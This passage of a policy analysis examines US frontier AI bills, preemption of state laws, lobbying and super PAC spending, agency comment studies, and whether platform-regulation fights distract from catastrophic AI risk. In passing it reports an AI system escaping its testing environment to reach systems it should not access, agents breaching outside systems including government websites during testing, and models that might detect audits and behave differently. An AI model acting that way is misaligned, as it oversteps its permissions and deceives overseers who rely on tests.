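The sponsors argued that a single standard would protect the public and give companies clear rules. Peters preferred it to a "fifty-state patchwork", and Obernolte spoke of "clear rules of the road" (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, reports supporters' view that consistent rules help innovation. Supporters of the 2022 privacy bill made the same argument, but it fits frontier models less well. State privacy laws covered many businesses, whereas only three states had passed frontier laws by June 2026, and those laws were similar and applied to a handful of companies that could easily afford to comply.

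A stronger argument for federal rules is that states can't manage these risks alone. A model that helps someone release a pathogen in Ohio endangers people in California, whatever law California has passed. Federal officials can compare a company's findings with secret intelligence, test models in laboratories cleared for nuclear weapons work, and order a company to stop using a model nationwide. When the FRONTIER Act came out, Houchin cited the example of an advanced AI system that she said had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to access. The act would have given the company three days to report a loss of control.

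This supports a federal law, but it does not show that Congress must also stop states from asking for the same information. The sponsors could have set a federal minimum, as the House did for children's safety in June. Some developers also want more federal involvement. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes early signs that AI is speeding up its own development and says governments need to see how the most advanced capabilities are changing. A company that asks for federal oversight has a clear interest in answering to one regulator instead of several.

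### Rival drafts in the autumn

Senators began negotiating their own bill, led by Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Thune and Klobuchar had worked together on an AI bill in 2023. Stan, relaying a Reuters report, writes that the new bill would require developers to design their most capable models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would let the government block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, and the negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. They had published no text by mid-September.

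Legislators carried the duty of care over from the children's online safety bills to bills on catastrophic risk, where courts would find it harder to apply. A court applying KOSA could compare a platform with other companies that had faced the same problem, and experts understand the harm. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, so courts would have little to compare a developer's conduct with. A power to block a release therefore matters more for catastrophic risk, because it does not depend on proving afterwards that a developer was careless.

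Cruz remained the main obstacle to other people's bills. In late September he blocked one to create an AI Safety Board, as he had blocked Hawley's bill on Section 230 in December 2023. But he was also negotiating at the time over the power to block models. He seems to have wanted a single bill, written in his committee, that would also override state laws.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a court involved, because in June an order that no judge had approved had cut it off from its own customers. But the FRONTIER Act lets officials act before a court hearing because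 a catastrophe could happen in the meantime. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws, although the company had supported SB 53 and opposed the 2025 ban. It admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

In November, Trahan proposed revisions to her bill, and Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy put forward an outline called SAFE AI.

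### What a Democratic Congress may change

Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January 2027, and every bill that has not passed by then will lapse. Maria Cantwell, who led the fight against the 2025 ban, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of Senate Commerce, and Frank Pallone to chair House Energy and Commerce, which has the FRONTIER Act. Pallone accepted federal rules in the KIDS Act that let states go further, and he may ask for the same on frontier models.

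The Democrats are unlikely to accept the June draft's approach to state law, an approach their own commission on AI rejected. California members will be a large part of the House majority, and their objections helped stop the 2022 privacy bill even though Pallone sponsored it. If a frontier bill overrides SB 53, Trahan will have to persuade these members that it gives Californians at least as much protection.

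Even so, a bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and President Trump can veto it. He has asked for a national standard that overrides state laws, so he has little reason to sign a testing bill that leaves them alone. Democrats could pass a federal minimum through the House and still have to trade some preemption for Republican votes. Legislators can't easily plan around an accident, but one could change this, as Houchin's use of the July escape suggests.

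New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets. If the large developers comply with it and SB 53 without much trouble, Obernolte and Trahan will find it harder to complain about a patchwork of state laws. They would then have to rely on their better argument, that only the federal government can order a company to stop using a dangerous model nationwide.

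## What lobbying reports, public comments and campaign money show

Coalition letters show which side a group took in public, but not what it spent or what evidence it gave officials. Lobbying reports, comments to federal agencies and campaign accounts provide some of this information.

### What a lobbying report leaves out

A company that employs lobbyists in Washington must file a report with Congress every quarter. It reports what it spent on lobbying in total and picks subjects from a standard list that includes copyright and telecommunications. Under each subject, it lists the bills or topics it raised, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the chambers of Congress or federal agencies they contacted. The law doesn't require the company to say which legislators they met, whether it wanted a bill to pass, or how much it spent on each subject.

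Because lobbying reports omit a company's position on a bill, they can hide a change in that position. Meta dropped its opposition to the Senate's KOSA bill in mid-June 2026, but a single line naming the bill in its April to June report would cover the weeks both before and after the change.

The missing breakdown makes it hard to compare Meta's lobbying over time. Meta, then called Facebook, spent about $16.7 million on federal lobbying in 2019, or $4.2 million a quarter. That year it faced Attorney General Barr's pressure over encryption, Hawley's bill on platforms' immunity and demands for a national privacy law. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, when KOSA, app stores and state AI laws were at issue. Inflation accounts for most of the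 increase. The totals don't show how much of the money now goes to lobbying on AI.

The lobbyists' names are more useful for tracing how earlier platform fights shaped AI coalitions. If the same person worked for a company on Section 230 in 2019 and on state AI laws in 2026, the company has reused its staff and their contacts. Pierson thought such reuse was one way early choices become hard to reverse.

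### Platform companies still spend more than AI developers

Lobbying reports don't include a figure for spending on AI, so any total depends on an assumption. If a company spends $6 million on lobbying in a year and lists AI among ten subjects, an analyst could count all $6 million or a tenth of it, and both would probably be wrong. According to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, a total that depends on a choice of this kind.

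The alternative is to add up everything that certain companies spent on federal lobbying, including on taxes or immigration. Issue One, which also campaigns for children's safety online, did this in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), as did POGO, a government watchdog, in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, also gives company totals, and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives them for the second quarter.

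| Period in 2026 | Companies | Federal lobbying on all subjects | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 11 technology, social media and AI companies, with their trade associations | $20 million | Issue One |
| January to June | Google | About $6.5 million | digi.no |
| January to June | Microsoft | About $5 million | digi.no |
| January to June | Anthropic | $3.53 million | digi.no |
| January to June | OpenAI | $2.22 million | digi.no |
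| April to June | OpenAI and Anthropic | $3.17 million | Stan |
| July to September | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | About $7.5 million | POGO |
| July to September | Meta | $5.9 million | Gold |

OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for a third of the total that they, Google and Microsoft spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Including Meta would lower that share to about a fifth, assuming Meta spent at its third-quarter rate. The two developers' share of lobbying on AI is probably higher, since Google and Meta also lobby on advertising, antitrust and many other issues.

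The growth has come mainly from the newer companies. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending from a year earlier and OpenAI nearly doubled its, while Google and Microsoft spent about what they had in previous years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have together spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

Counts of lobbying spending don't always agree. POGO's percentages imply that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $3.17 million, which leaves about $2.9 million for Nvidia. Yet Stan reported that Anthropic outspent Nvidia that quarter, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. One count may include Nvidia's fees to outside lobbying firms while the other does not.

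None of these counts covers the groups that lobby for AI safety, so their share is unknown, but they probably have far less to spend than the companies. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one such group, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is an overstatement, because POGO's total includes Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 in California.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

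Federal agencies usually ask the public for written comments on a planned rule and keep them in a file called a docket. The FCC's 2017 docket on repealing net neutrality shows that the number of comments is not a reliable measure of public opinion, although campaigners like to cite it as one.

In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on the FCC's 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules were fake. About 8.5 million came from a repeal campaign funded by broadband companies. Its organisers hired marketing firms to sign up supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of these firms used real people's names without their consent. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. A 19-year-old college student used software to send another 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under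 invented names. Because the marketing firms and the student produced most of the comments, the totals are a poor measure of public opinion.

Counting comments can mislead even when a mass campaign is genuine. Two comments on AI and copyright, one from a film animator and one from a small business owner, both began with the writer describing themselves as an everyday American and continued in nearly identical words. Both writers may have been sincere, but an official would learn almost nothing new from the second comment.

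### Who supplies evidence on AI

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used that pair in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* to show what they removed from their data. They searched the government's official journal for terms such as "open model weights", the subject of NTIA's 2024 consultation, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies in which the government had published some response. These held 13,698 comments. They dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates and files without usable text, which left 2,664 comments.

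The researchers sorted the commenters into six types. An AI model looked up each organisation and gave it the federal code for its main line of business, which the researchers converted into a type. In a test on 100 organisations the model was right 84% of the time, and the researchers kept only its most confident answers. They also used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited and to help classify them as research, law, government documents or websites.

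The table gives the researchers' estimates for a comment of typical length, worked out from their figure of about four sources for a business.

| Type of commenter | Sources cited | What they cited more than businesses did |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9.6 | Research articles, at about eight times the rate |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | Every type of source, at two to three times the rate |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | Research articles and government documents |
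| Trade associations | 6.7 | Legal sources, at about three times the rate, and government documents |
| Businesses | 4.0 | (They cited mostly websites) |
| Individuals | 2.5 | Nothing; they cited fewer sources of every type |

The differences among the top four types could be due to chance, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did. Tran and colleagues wanted to test the theory of information capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can match. Businesses submitted the most comments, 709, but supplied less evidence per comment than most other organisations. The researchers therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone.

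The study doesn't measure what officials did with the evidence, and many of the dockets have not led to a rule. It reviews earlier research that found businesses have more influence than others on final rules. Companies can also make their case in meetings, which produce no citations to count. A company's most useful evidence may be its own experience or test results, which it can include in a comment without citing anything.

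The study's title comes from a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen the choices before officials, and "issue advocates", who narrow them. Tran and colleagues put civil society groups in the first category because they cite many kinds of source. That inference is weak, since a group can cite twenty papers and choose them all because they support a ban. The researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies each comment favoured.

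Their finding about self-citation is stronger. Of the 779 commenters they examined for this, 38 made 55% of all self-citations. Thirteen were civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. If a few organisations do steer regulators with their own research, they won't all be companies.

Companies mostly cited informal sources, while their trade associations argued from law and government documents. This fits the history of the platform fights, in which CCIA and NetChoice argued in much the same way for Google and Meta over Section 230 and children's safety.

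### Fairshake and its imitators

Campaign finance reports show more clearly what donors want, because a committee has to report which candidate it spent money for or against. As Urwin explains in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, a super PAC can raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals if it gives nothing directly to a candidate's campaign. It must name its donors, but related nonprofits often don't have to.

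The cryptocurrency industry set the pattern with Fairshake, a super PAC founded in 2023 with money from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. It had one arm for each party, helped friendly candidates in safe seats and spent heavily against a few opponents as a warning to the rest. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $133 million and took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticized the industry.

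Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although crypto committees spent $64 million to stop him. Fairshake's spokesman pointed out that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that this record means little, because Fairshake's candidate was already a clear or likely favourite in 74 of the races, all of which it won. It won 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went on candidates who lost.

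AI companies and investors closely copied Fairshake with Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It also has one arm for each party and supports a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. By June 2026 it had raised over $100 million and taken sides in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

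In December 2025 Senator Thom Tillis told Quartz (2025) that AI companies were "sort of operating as one". By February 2026 they were divided. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, had set up the rival Public First network to support candidates who want stronger rules, and Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to its nonprofit, saying "We don't want to sit on the sidelines". According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because money for advertising and education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

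Meta has put campaign money into state elections. In 2025 it set up one political committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. In a statement to CIO Dive, it complained that legislators had introduced more than 1,100 AI bills that year, adding to a patchwork of state laws. Meta has put $65 million into such committees, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). That is more than it would spend on federal lobbying in two and a half years at its recent rate. Google and Meta also back a third committee for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

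Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits. That is more than twice the $79 million that AI committees spent on House and Senate races, but the gifts also include money for nonprofits and state races, and money that nobody has spent yet.

### What the AI money bought in 2026

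The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had kept the author of a frontier AI law out of Congress but had not clearly gained a vote against such laws.

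After that the industry grew cautious. By late October AI committees had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million.

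Public First had a better result in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, the Republican who had urged the Commerce Department to act on the growing number of state AI laws. Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the state's 2024 AI law. But most Republicans whom either side of the industry backed in close races lost, and Public First lost more money on Bores than Leading the Future did in South Carolina.

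These results don't show that voters wanted stricter rules on AI models. Democrats won both chambers, so many Republican candidates would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Voters who did have AI in mind were often thinking about data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats. Opposition to data centres is not evidence that voters want models tested for dangerous capabilities.

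The committees may still influence Congress. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores could decide not to sponsor a frontier AI bill, and campaign finance records would not show that decision. White argues that the committees' power rests on fear of such spending, and that Brown's victory has weakened it. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, though Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

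### Which links to the platform fights hold up

Hawley told Quartz that the AI companies are "replaying what they did with social media". The records largely support this for Meta, which fought state and federal rules as a social media company and still spends more on federal lobbying than its large rivals. Its complaint about a patchwork of state AI laws is the same one businesses made about privacy laws in 2022. The comparison fits OpenAI and Anthropic poorly, because neither had a social media business to defend and they have funded opposite sides in the same elections.

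The best-documented link is between cryptocurrency and AI. Andreessen Horowitz gave money to both the cryptocurrency committee Fairshake and the newer AI committee Leading the Future, and Josh Vlasto, who had worked for Fairshake, helps to run Leading the Future. A connection to the encryption fight of the 1990s is much more speculative. Marc Andreessen may remember the export controls on Netscape's browser, but his firm also has large investments in AI, and campaign filings show how much a donor gave but not why.

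Carson's role shows that the campaign against preemption and the money for AI safety candidates share a leader, but not that Public First pays the children's or net neutrality groups that signed letters on the same side. Researchers will be able to check for such payments in nonprofits' tax returns, which list their larger grants but usually come out a year or more later.

Comments to agencies could show directly who has moved from fights over platform regulation to AI policy, but the Tran study wasn't designed to test this. It puts a veteran like EFF in the same category as a group founded last year to prevent AI catastrophes. To find the veterans, someone would have to match the names in the 40 AI dockets against those in the FCC's net neutrality files, after removing the 18 million fake comments.

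## Whether the inheritance helps or distorts attention to catastrophic and alignment risks

The platform fights gave AI policy experienced campaigners, some familiar legal tools and a number of old quarrels. People who think this helps with catastrophic risk can argue as follows:

1. Groups from the earlier fights defended the states' power to legislate, and state laws on frontier models survived as a result.
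2. Liability and the duty of care, the tools those groups favour, can apply to a catastrophe as well as to an eating disorder.
3. Both parties distrust the big platforms, so a bill that restrains technology companies can win votes from both.

If all three are true, people who worry about catastrophe have gained allies, tools and votes that might otherwise have taken them a decade to build. The opposite case has four premises:

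1. The inherited tools protect people who use a product. They miss a model that a company uses only internally, and a model that behaves well when tested and badly afterwards.
2. The parties never settled their quarrel over online censorship, and it will divide them over AI too.
3. Legislators use safety rules as bargaining chips, and groups with older causes have more to bargain with.
4. Officials have limited time, so familiar harms take attention from unfamiliar ones.

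If these claims are true, Congress and the states could pass many AI laws without addressing the gravest dangers. Both sides could be partly right, because one argument mostly concerns whether laws survive and the other concerns what they contain.

### Allies in 2025, a possible trade in 2026

The defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws is the best evidence that the older groups helped. The ban might have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, and few of the organisations that signed the letter against the ban worked on AI safety.

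It is harder to say whether the campaigners were necessary. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors also opposed the ban, and most would have defended their states' powers even if nobody had campaigned against Facebook. Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind ended the ban, was protecting Tennessee's musicians as well as children.

*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people concerned about AI risk, argues that worry about one AI danger seldom comes at the expense of another. That was true of the 2025 vote, which protected every kind of state AI law at once. It was less true of the White House offer in June 2026, which *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes as online safety laws in exchange for preemption. Supporters of online safety laws could have gained them at the expense of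 frontier model laws that other people supported.

Nobody had completed such a trade by early December 2026, so it was still only a risk. The platform fights may not be the cause either, since Congress offers preemption in exchange for federal rules in many fields. Bargaining can also strengthen safety rules, as it did when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned their June draft into the FRONTIER Act. AI safety groups could judge that bargain for themselves, a choice they would not have had if children's groups and the White House had settled the matter between them.

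### What lawsuits and a duty of care can reach

A duty to take reasonable care can apply to any kind of harm. California's SB 1047 would have applied one to mass casualties, and senators were drafting another for AI companies in September 2026. Florida tried to take the idea further in its case against OpenAI. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state sought to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a court agreed, it would control how a company builds models as well as compensating people after an injury.

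American courts, however, have been slow to hold software makers responsible for physical harm. Michael Frank of CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2023 that private contracts and settlements resolve many software disputes. He cited two legal scholars who had found no court ruling that a software engineer was professionally negligent for failing to write reasonably secure code. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, prosecutors charged the woman behind the wheel but not the company, even though its software had failed to recognise that the victim was crossing the street. The lawsuits over chatbots may change this, but the most important one so far ended in a settlement.

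Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent once the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but because the company can't pay more than it has, its expected loss in court is at most $50 million, a fortieth as much. If it considered only its legal exposure, it would spend far too little on prevention. A lawsuit over one teenager's death does not have this problem, because a large company can pay the full amount.

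There is also a gap for internal models, because the children's bills do not cover a model that no customer can reach. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 AI companies disclosed new cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during testing. The owner of a hacked website could sue under ordinary law, but only after the breach.

An auditor of a social network can examine what its software showed to millions of people, and the software does not change its output because it is being audited. Appel notes that generative models are already harder to audit than social media algorithms because they are probabilistic, so the same question can produce different answers. A model that could detect a test and behave differently during it would be even harder to audit. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions when they detected an official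 test, and regulators took years to find out. An AI model might do something similar without even its developer knowing.

The people who drafted the frontier bills had seen these gaps, and their clauses on deceptive models and internal use show that experience with social media did not stop legislators from adding tools made for AI. The bills still depend heavily on tests and companies' own reports, and a model that could deceive its testers would weaken both. AI-specific rules would have this weakness even without the precedent of platform regulation.

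One idea from the platform fights would directly help address these risks. In 2022, researchers asked for a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for legitimate research on social media companies' systems. Others made the same request for generative AI in 2024, as Appel describes. Someone testing whether a model will help make a weapon needs that protection at least as much as someone studying a news feed.

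### How AI becomes a party issue

Jacobson and colleagues studied how American legislators came to divide over AI, using a survey and four state laws. In December 2021 they emailed 7,355 state legislators, nearly all in the country. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, or about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

Among respondents, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Similar shares of Democrats (53%) and Republicans (48%) thought the risks of personalised recommendations, such as those on social media, outweighed the benefits. This supports the premise that distrust of platforms crosses party lines. However, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think the risks of police use of AI outweighed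 the benefits (51% against 18%) and to prefer formal regulation to softer measures (67% against 38%).

The four laws show how such differences appear or stay hidden. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, but some legislators denied this. Supporters then stressed that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. They dropped the requirement to show that it was free of bias, kept the requirement to open it to public inspection, and won a unanimous vote. A trade group for bail insurers had helped draft the bill because the software threatened their business.

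In Illinois, legislators from both parties voted in 2019 to require employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. A 2021 amendment required employers to report applicants' race if AI alone decided who got an interview in person. A group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, some Republicans supported a Colorado law that paused new purchases of facial recognition by schools as well as police forces. Six academics had testified for it.

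Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things can trigger a party split: how sponsors define the problem, which tools they choose, who speaks for the bill, and which policy subsystem it falls into. They call deliberately choosing a friendly subsystem "subsystem shopping". Colorado's sponsors did this when they put schools and police in one bill. If they are right, legislators partly choose which earlier fights they inherit. A legislator who presents AI as a civil rights problem will probably face the old fight over race, while one who presents the same software as impossible to inspect may avoid it.

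None of the four laws concerned catastrophic risk, but the later SB 53 fits their pattern. It requires companies to produce plans and reports, the kind of tool that both parties readily accepted in Idaho and Illinois. Jacobson and colleagues warn that such agreement may be a "pseudo-consensus". Some Republicans may accept disclosure to head off stronger rules, while some Democrats may accept it as a first step towards them. That agreement could produce a reporting law and then fail when someone proposes a power to stop a model.

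The study ended before ChatGPT came out, had a very low response rate, and covered only bills that passed, so it could not include any that party conflict had blocked.

### Frank's forecast

In the same 2023 article, Frank predicted that regulating content was "likely to shatter any bipartisan consensus on AI policy". He reasoned that the parties wanted opposite changes to Section 230.

Members of both parties have since backed several AI measures, including the GUARD Act and the FRONTIER Act. A House committee split along party lines over the first version of the KIDS Act, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) describes revisions that addressed Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws, not censorship. The full House then passed the bill with votes from both parties. The remaining dispute was between the House and Senate over the bill's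 strength. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Frank's prediction was more accurate for laws affecting what a model may say about contested subjects. President Trump's December 2025 order and xAI's lawsuit against Colorado both targeted such state rules. This is recognisably the old dispute over platform bias, applied to chatbots' answers instead of users' posts.

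So the forecast was too broad, though Congress did not test it fully. Most of the bills that won support from both parties set rules for product design, the age of users or model testing, and leave out political speech. Sponsors may have learned to do this from the social media fights, in which case Frank was right about the danger and the sponsors avoided it.

Party conflict over catastrophic risk grew in September 2026, but for reasons that had little to do with censorship. Lau and colleagues report that Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and that Republican senators blocked attempts to pass two safety bills quickly. Even Trump's position was not fixed, since on 29 September he joined leading AI executives in signing an accord on the safety of frontier models.

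### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of the AI safety movement often say that it distracts from present harms. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line in a reply defending discussion of AI doomsday. The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes the fullest version of the critics' argument. It holds that concern about existential risk (risk to humanity's survival) became prominent in 2023 and often "eclipsed" the material harms that companies were already causing, and that officials then paid less attention to enforcing existing laws.

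AI Now also argues that the safety agenda brought governments closer to the industry. Most of the resulting measures were voluntary. Companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic worked with the new government safety institutes on testing, so officials came to depend on the industry's experts. When California proposed binding rules in SB 1047, large parts of the industry fought them. In AI Now's account, executives who had called for regulation in 2023 dropped the idea as soon as the politics changed.

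The EU's code of practice and the Digital Omnibus somewhat support this argument, since both put rules on extreme risks ahead of rules on discrimination. AI Now was also right about voluntary measures at the federal level, where there was still no binding safety law in December 2026. But this shows that companies resisted regulation of every kind, not that civil rights enforcement would have been stronger if nobody had mentioned extinction.

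*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested the distraction claim on members of the public in 2024. The 10,800 participants were mostly Americans. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated different dangers. In the last experiment, which separated the measures most clearly, they rated how capable AI was of causing each danger, how likely the danger was and how serious it would be.

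Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. The third experiment found no such drop. People thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

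The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the *Nature* editorial's worry. But they measured opinions shortly after participants saw a few headlines, and a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a committee can find time for both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

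Hoes and Gilardi also did not test whether reading about present harms reduces concern about catastrophe, which is the question that matters for the inheritance. One of their groups read only about immediate harms, and the data are public, so another researcher could look for the effect.

### Whether present harms crowd out catastrophe

Evidence from state governments fits the reverse worry better. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from the 18 state AI committees that had published one. It recorded every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents. The table gives the share of the repository's documents and of the committees' reports that mentioned each risk.

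| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 44% |
| Toxic content | 33% | 27% |
| Models that work worse for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Models that nobody can inspect or explain | 33% | 50% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

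No committee mentioned an AI pursuing its own goals, which is roughly what alignment-specific risk means. The article's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but its table gives 16%. The table's figure corresponds to three of the 18 reports, while no whole number of reports produces 13%.

The comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. The research documents were catalogued because they classify AI risks, whereas ten of the 18 committees were also considering how their own governments could use AI. A committee studying chatbots for state offices has little reason to discuss weapons. Still, Migineishvili's team was mainly interested in social harms, and one member works for CDT, so they had no obvious reason to look for neglect of extreme risks.

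The figures give little support to the idea that the platform fights caused the neglect. If old campaigns had set the agenda, privacy and toxic content should have stood out, but both appeared less often in the state reports than in the research. The committees gave extra attention to unequal performance and to software that nobody can explain, which are problems for an agency about to buy a hiring or benefits system. Industry's role may also matter. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies and three from civic groups, and across the states the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks.

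The reports were also a poor guide to legislation. California's 2023 report, like the others, did not mention AI pursuing its own goals, but two years later the state passed a law that covers models deceiving their developers. An Illinois task force reported in 2024, and the state passed its own frontier AI bill in 2026. People from AI safety groups raised the subject with legislatures when official committees had not.

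News coverage shows a similar pattern. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used an AI model to find those that described harm from AI, and kept 16,312. About half (50.6%) mentioned harm to society and a third (32.9%) harm to legal rights. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of all the articles and 6.7% of the North American ones. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks a little more often than left-leaning ones, 9.1% against 6.8%.

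The 7.24% probably understates the coverage of catastrophe, because the researchers counted instructions for chemical and biological weapons under "content safety" along with deepfakes and abuse. The labels are also rough. Allaham and colleagues reported only the six of twelve categories on which the model did well enough, and the model could not read articles behind paywalls. The most common subject within societal harm was the economy, including lost jobs, at 25.3% of all articles. Little of that worry comes from the fights over Section 230 or net neutrality.

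Familiar harms may even bring people to the subject. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health than when it was about extinction. The researchers work mostly in campaigning and public policy, and wanted to know how to mobilise the public. Their result supports the case for joining older campaigns, but it measures concern rather than support for particular policies. Someone who becomes worried about AI because of a child's chatbot will probably support age checks, but may not support testing models for bioweapons.

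### How to tell inheritance from other explanations

All these findings have explanations that do not involve earlier fights over platforms. Committees and journalists usually discuss past harms before possible future ones, with or without a history of fighting Facebook. Party loyalty, business interest and rivalry with China explain many votes. To distinguish these explanations from inheritance, researchers would need cases where inheritance predicts a different outcome.

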